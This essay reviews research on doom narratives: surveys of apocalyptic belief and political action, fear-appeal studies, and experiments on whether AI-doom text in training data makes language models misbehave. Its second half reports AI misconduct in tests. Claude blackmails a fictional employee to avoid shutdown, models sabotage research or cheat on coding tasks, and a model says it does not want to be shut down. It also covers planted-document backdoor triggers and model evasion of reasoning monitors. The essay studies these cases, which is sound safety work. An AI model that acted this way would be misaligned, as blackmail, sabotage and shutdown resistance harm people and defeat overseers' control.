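Billet and colleagues were puzzled that people who thought the end would be good supported more extreme action against global risks. Billet's partial explanation, given in DW, is that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can live with threats that distress others. That would explain why they tolerate risk, but not why they want drastic measures against it. The choice of measures may be part of the reason, since a person who looks forward to a new age might like the idea of overthrowing the present order, whether or not it would prevent a pandemic. The researchers found that religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking couldn't account for the result, so this explanation may be wrong too.

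Some other evidence suggests that hope for an afterlife makes the end easier to accept. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies that found this among people who believe in literal immortality. Research on end-times belief and climate change is mixed, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026), which mentions a study of young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal rather than mere destruction.

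### How much the survey can explain

StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. The 15% figure corresponds to a combined correlation of about 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is large for a survey of attitudes, though most of the variation has other sources. StudyFinds compares these figures with the less than 6% explained by political conservatism, but that figure is for how well conservatism predicts beliefs about the end, not attitudes to risk.

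Some of the relationship may also come from overlap between the questions. A person who thinks that human technology will destroy the world within decades has already partly answered whether dangerous technology is a severe risk.

With participants divided among five types of risk, only about 280 would have answered questions about technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. The overall results are therefore weak evidence of how people who expect the end would respond to AI specifically.

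The survey can't show that expecting the end makes people support extreme action, because the researchers assigned the risks at random but couldn't assign the beliefs. Anxious people, for example, might both expect the end and want drastic measures. The researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism and several other traits, which makes some alternative explanations less likely, but they can't have measured everything that might matter. All the participants lived in North America, and none belonged to a religion with a cyclical view of time.

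Billet goes beyond this evidence when he says, in UC Irvine's summary, that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His own survey found that people who expected the end soon were more willing to act. Both could be true if the discouraged young people also feel they have no influence.

### A future that is bleak and out of control

Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, surveyed 2,053 Americans in April 2024 and described the results for the university's Center for Political Studies. She defined an "apocalyptic mindset" as the belief that America's future is both bleak and uncontrollable, combining two beliefs that Billet and colleagues measured separately. She asked five questions, including how dark the country's future looked and whether it would be possible to overcome its problems.

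Among the most pessimistic third, average motivation to vote in the 2024 presidential election was about 10% lower. They were also less likely to go to rallies, donate to campaigns, volunteer or talk to others about voting. The mindset predicted this kind of activity better than education or age. Democrats and Republicans didn't differ on the scale, so it probably didn't just measure dislike of the party in power.

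The average score was roughly 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that Americans in general were moderately gloomy. Goods took the fact that 56% of people scored above the average to show that extreme pessimism isn't a fringe belief. This is weaker evidence, because about half the people in almost any survey score above the average.

The two surveys asked about different actions, and a person might not vote but still want the government overthrown. The surveys' results are at least compatible with the idea that people withdraw when they think they can't change the future, rather than when they only think it will be bad. Goods's study can't confirm this, because her scale mixes the two beliefs and the study is also correlational. The influence may run the other way, with people who already take little part in politics coming to see the country's problems as impossible to solve.

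She warns that withdrawal can make a bad future more likely, much as governments that think an AI race is inevitable are more likely to race.

### Do headlines about extinction distract people?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction will draw attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The researchers randomly assigned what each person read, so the experiments can show cause and effect.

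One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI might cause, how likely this was, and how serious it would be. The first experiment took place in the United States in February 2024, the next in Britain and the United States in May, and the last in the United States in June.

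Headlines about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

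The May experiment gave one hint that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. People who had read about it rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result just missed the usual standard for significance after a correction for the large number of tests. In June, with more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all were false, about three or four would still pass an uncorrected 5% test by luck, so it was sensible to repeat the experiment before drawing a conclusion.

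This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the minutes after reading them. Critics who speak of distraction are often concerned with larger effects, such as which laws politicians pass or which research donors fund, and people's ratings of risks can't show whether those effects occur. Hoes was suitably cautious when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

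The ratings also can't show whether the headlines discouraged anyone, because a reader who became more worried about extinction would give the same answers whether the worry made them more willing to act or more inclined to give up.

### Fear with a plan

Research on health warnings deals more directly with whether frightened people act. In 1965 the psychologists Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. All the booklets recommended a free vaccination. Some students also received a specific plan, with a campus map showing the health centre and a request to work out when they could go. About 28% of the students with a plan got vaccinated, compared with about 3% of those who read a warning without a plan. Students who read the more frightening booklets were about as likely to get vaccinated as those who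 read the milder ones.

In 1992 the health communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation for such results. In this account, frightened people try to control the danger if they think they can do something about it, and otherwise try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Witte distinguished two beliefs that make a response seem workable, namely that the recommended action would succeed and that the person is able to do it.

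Later reviews disagree about how much depends on these beliefs. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reviewed only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured behaviour. They found that threats worked only when people felt able to respond. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined a much larger set of studies, with more than 27,000 participants, and found that frightening messages generally had a moderate effect in the intended direction. Messages worked better when they assured people they could respond, but usually still worked without that assurance. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

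The larger review gives little support to the fear that alarming messages generally paralyse people. But its measures included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour, and most of the research is about health. People can protect themselves by getting vaccinated even if nobody else does, but protection from a superintelligence would depend on a treaty or a law, which works only if enough other people support it.

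MIRI's campaign encourages one of Witte's two beliefs, because MIRI proposes a worldwide ban and argues that it would work. Persuading ordinary readers that they can help bring about the ban is harder. Researchers could test how much this matters with an AI version of the tetanus study. They would show all participants the same warning about extinction, give half of them the name of a bill and their representative's phone number, and count the calls from each group.

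## Whether stories of AI doom make AI systems behave worse

A language model learns by predicting text, much of it from the internet. That text includes novels about murderous computers, reports of AI systems that deceived their testers, and essays on why a superintelligence would kill everyone. Amodei called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, and some researchers worry that this is literally true of language models, because a model that learns from text in which AI systems behave badly may come to behave badly itself. They call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment.

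Suppose a model has to continue a story in which engineers are about to switch off an AI. If the AI resists in most such stories, the best prediction is that it will resist in this one too. Later training favours a helpful AI assistant, one of the many characters the model can imitate. If that training never covers a threatened shutdown, the model may do what AIs usually do in the text it learned from.

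Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies whether stories of AI doom make AI systems behave worse, says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical". Testing it properly is expensive because it requires training several models that differ only in the text about AI in their training data.

### Models trained from scratch

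In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with small models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion higher-quality tokens in a stage called midtraining.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For a second, they removed most text about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the web documents. They trained a third on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and a fourth on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well. Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

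The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, an aligned one and a misaligned one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal of its own. In one question, inspired by a passage in "AI 2027", the model has to design its successor and choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover.

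The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The "Afterwards" figures are for models that had been through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two rows are for extra models that got the bad examples only late in training.

| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, afterwards | Held-out, afterwards |
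|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Bad examples at the very end only | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Among the models that got the same kind of text throughout, good examples had by far the largest effect. Bad examples raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points, to 51%, on the matched questions and not at all on the others. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so this result is little evidence of a tendency to choose the misaligned one. After post-training, the model given bad examples did better than those given ordinary or filtered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later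 training to target.

The models in the late rows are more worrying. They chose the misaligned option well over half the time, including on held-out questions, and after post-training they were worse than the ordinary model. The model that saw bad examples throughout training behaved better, even though it saw as many in midtraining as the late models did and ten times as many before that. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They had the resources for only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The safest reading is that bad examples can do lasting harm when concentrated near the end of training, but did little when spread throughout it.

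The filtered model is weaker evidence that doom stories cause bad behavior than it appears. Its filter removed doom stories but also neutral writing about AI, such as a news report on a university discussion of military ethics. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore shows the effect of teaching a model very little about AI of any kind, and it is impossible to tell from this result how much of the drop came from removing the doom stories.

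All the results come from small models, multiple-choice answers and synthetic text. A model that picks the honest option in a quiz might still cheat when it has a long task and real tools. The good examples also closely resembled the test, with about 2,800 documents for each matched question. When the researchers instead used fiction with admirable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse. Good examples also didn't protect models against later damage. After further training on subtly bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four main models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

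OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size from another developer, chose the misaligned option on 8% of the matched questions under the same instruction, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples throughout. The two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but OLMo 2's score suggests that a model can do well on this test with ordinary training, without specially added stories.

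### Larger models and later training

In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, as described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems. It left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

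On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies given either set of documents behaved at least as well as the copy given neither. The copy with bad examples did best on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, and the copy with good examples did best on a blackmail test. When the copies had to carry out tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores were about the same.

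OpenAI suspects that documents of either kind make alignment more prominent in the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. It calls the experiments preliminary, and 340 million tokens of documents per copy may have been too few. Still, the result is evidence against both the view that doom stories cause misalignment and the hope that cheerful stories can fix it.

A very small number of examples in later training can also override what a model learned earlier. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models to assign ships to trade routes in an invented world. They first trained one large model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then on 8,192 practice cases in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90%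 of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers changed 2% of the practice cases to favour profit. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter much as before.

This experiment wasn't about doom, but it suggests that a little contrary training may also override an expectation picked up from stories. Earlier text seems to matter most in situations that the later training doesn't cover. Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in that training, and on those the earlier documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the same large model.

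The AI Futures Project has an interest in the answer, since its "AI 2027" is a detailed story about AI systems that deceive people. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the general idea is sound but that the effect needs unusual conditions. The prophecy usually has to be extremely prominent in the training text, and developers have to do little afterwards to correct it. It cites a study of models that learned to cheat for high scores, in which even simple training in good behaviour removed most of the tendency. OpenAI's results fit this argument quite well. The late rows in Tice and colleagues' table meet the first condition, but those models stayed worse after ordinary post-training. However, that training dealt mostly with misuse and offensive content rather than deception or seeking power, so it may have left the models' earlier expectations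 about AI uncorrected.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

The most famous suspected case is the experiment in which Claude, facing shutdown, sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee. In the emails Claude was reading, it found that the employee was having an affair. In May 2026 Anthropic published an investigation, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, which considered three causes:

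1. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Claude had drawn a bad lesson from some other part of its training.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and Claude fell back on expectations from its original training text.

They think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with access to email.

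Several results support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if safety training had attached good behaviour to the character "Claude" more than to AI systems in general. Training on fictional stories about AI systems with good values also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

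Kutasov and colleagues also checked how models changed during reinforcement learning. Models trained on the special documents kept their improvement, and a model trained without them improved too. The researchers take this as evidence against the first two causes. But they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the check is weaker evidence about whether coding or other tasks had taught Claude something bad.

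The researchers did not test whether science fiction caused the problem. They write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they don't describe training a version of Claude without it. An improvement from good stories doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem, because good stories might help by teaching Claude how to behave in situations that no earlier text had covered well.

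Teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour worked best in Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the tests, which only cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives careful advice worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. This is encouraging because those conversations are so different from the tests. However, Anthropic says its tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they don't cover.

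### Learning from human characters

Even if Claude did learn blackmail from fiction, the blackmailers in those stories may have been people rather than AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, tested whether an AI assistant picks up habits from stories with no AI in them. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives good advice until the other person is insulting, then gives harmful advice that sounds helpful.

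Afterwards, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1%. The test conversations covered situations that weren't in the stories, so the model had learned a general pattern, not just particular sentences.

The assistant also learned more from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. In preliminary experiments, portraying the characters as AI systems didn't clearly increase their influence.

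If this holds for ordinary training, a story about a courteous adviser who betrays a rude client could affect a model's behavior more than one about a killer robot. *Story Imprinting* mentions a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues that also suggests this. They estimated which training documents most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down, and one of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. Removing every story about rebellious AI from the training data would still leave many stories about people that could influence how a model behaves.

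The researchers trained finished models on a concentrated set of artificial stories, which is very different from scattering the same stories through trillions of words of training text. When they mixed the stories with other text, the models still learned simple habits, but in some experiments the effect was much weaker.

### Whether to stop writing about AI risk

Some people told the AI Futures Project that it shouldn't publish scenarios like "AI 2027" because they might cause the misalignment they describe. Writers who followed this advice would give up a lot for a benefit that is probably tiny.

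A 2,000-word essay is about 2,700 tokens, or roughly one part in 200 million of the training data for Tice and colleagues' small models. One model's data included, throughout training, the equivalent of about two million such essays about AI systems behaving badly. After post-training, it behaved better than the model trained without them. The bad examples that did damage when added late in training were equivalent to about 185,000 essays, but the company, not the writer, controls what goes into the last stage of training.

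Even a small share of the training text can do harm. *Story Imprinting* cites research in which a small and nearly constant number of planted documents was enough to give models a hidden trigger. But those documents repeat the same unusual pattern, whereas people who write about AI risk describe many different dangers and often disagree. And if one person stopped writing about AI risk, decades of novels and films would still be in the training text.

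The harm from silence is easier to see. Voters and officials couldn't weigh a treaty or a safety law without hearing what it was meant to prevent. If companies kept quiet about their failures, other laboratories wouldn't know to look for the same ones, and researchers who couldn't describe deception by AI systems couldn't design tests for it. Silence would even hinder the remedy. Tice and colleagues built their scenarios from writing on AI safety, and their good examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, which requires describing the action.

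Developers have several options that don't require people to stop writing about AI doom. They can filter the training text, but in Tice and colleagues' experiment filtering helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well, and it helped little more once those examples were included. Filtering makes more sense for narrow subjects, such as detailed accounts of how companies monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model detect when it isn't being monitored. Worried writers can ask companies not to collect their pages, but companies can ignore the request.

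Developers can also add text that explains how they want a model to behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which explanation they had trained on first. This method also substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests like the blackmail test. Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average score of Tice and colleagues' model on tests of general ability by about four percentage points, and adding them late lowered it by less.

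Baines and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on such text alone, since a few contradictory examples can undo its effect. Developers still have to check that later training rewards what the documents recommend and covers the situations in which a model will act on its own.

A stronger case for keeping quiet about AI doom would need an experiment that nobody seems to have done. Researchers would train two large models identically, except for removing frightening writing about AI from one model's text, and put both through the full training that companies now use. If the model trained without that writing still behaved much better on realistic tasks, doom stories would be a real hazard. Even then, a developer could remove the stories from its training data and leave them online for people to read.
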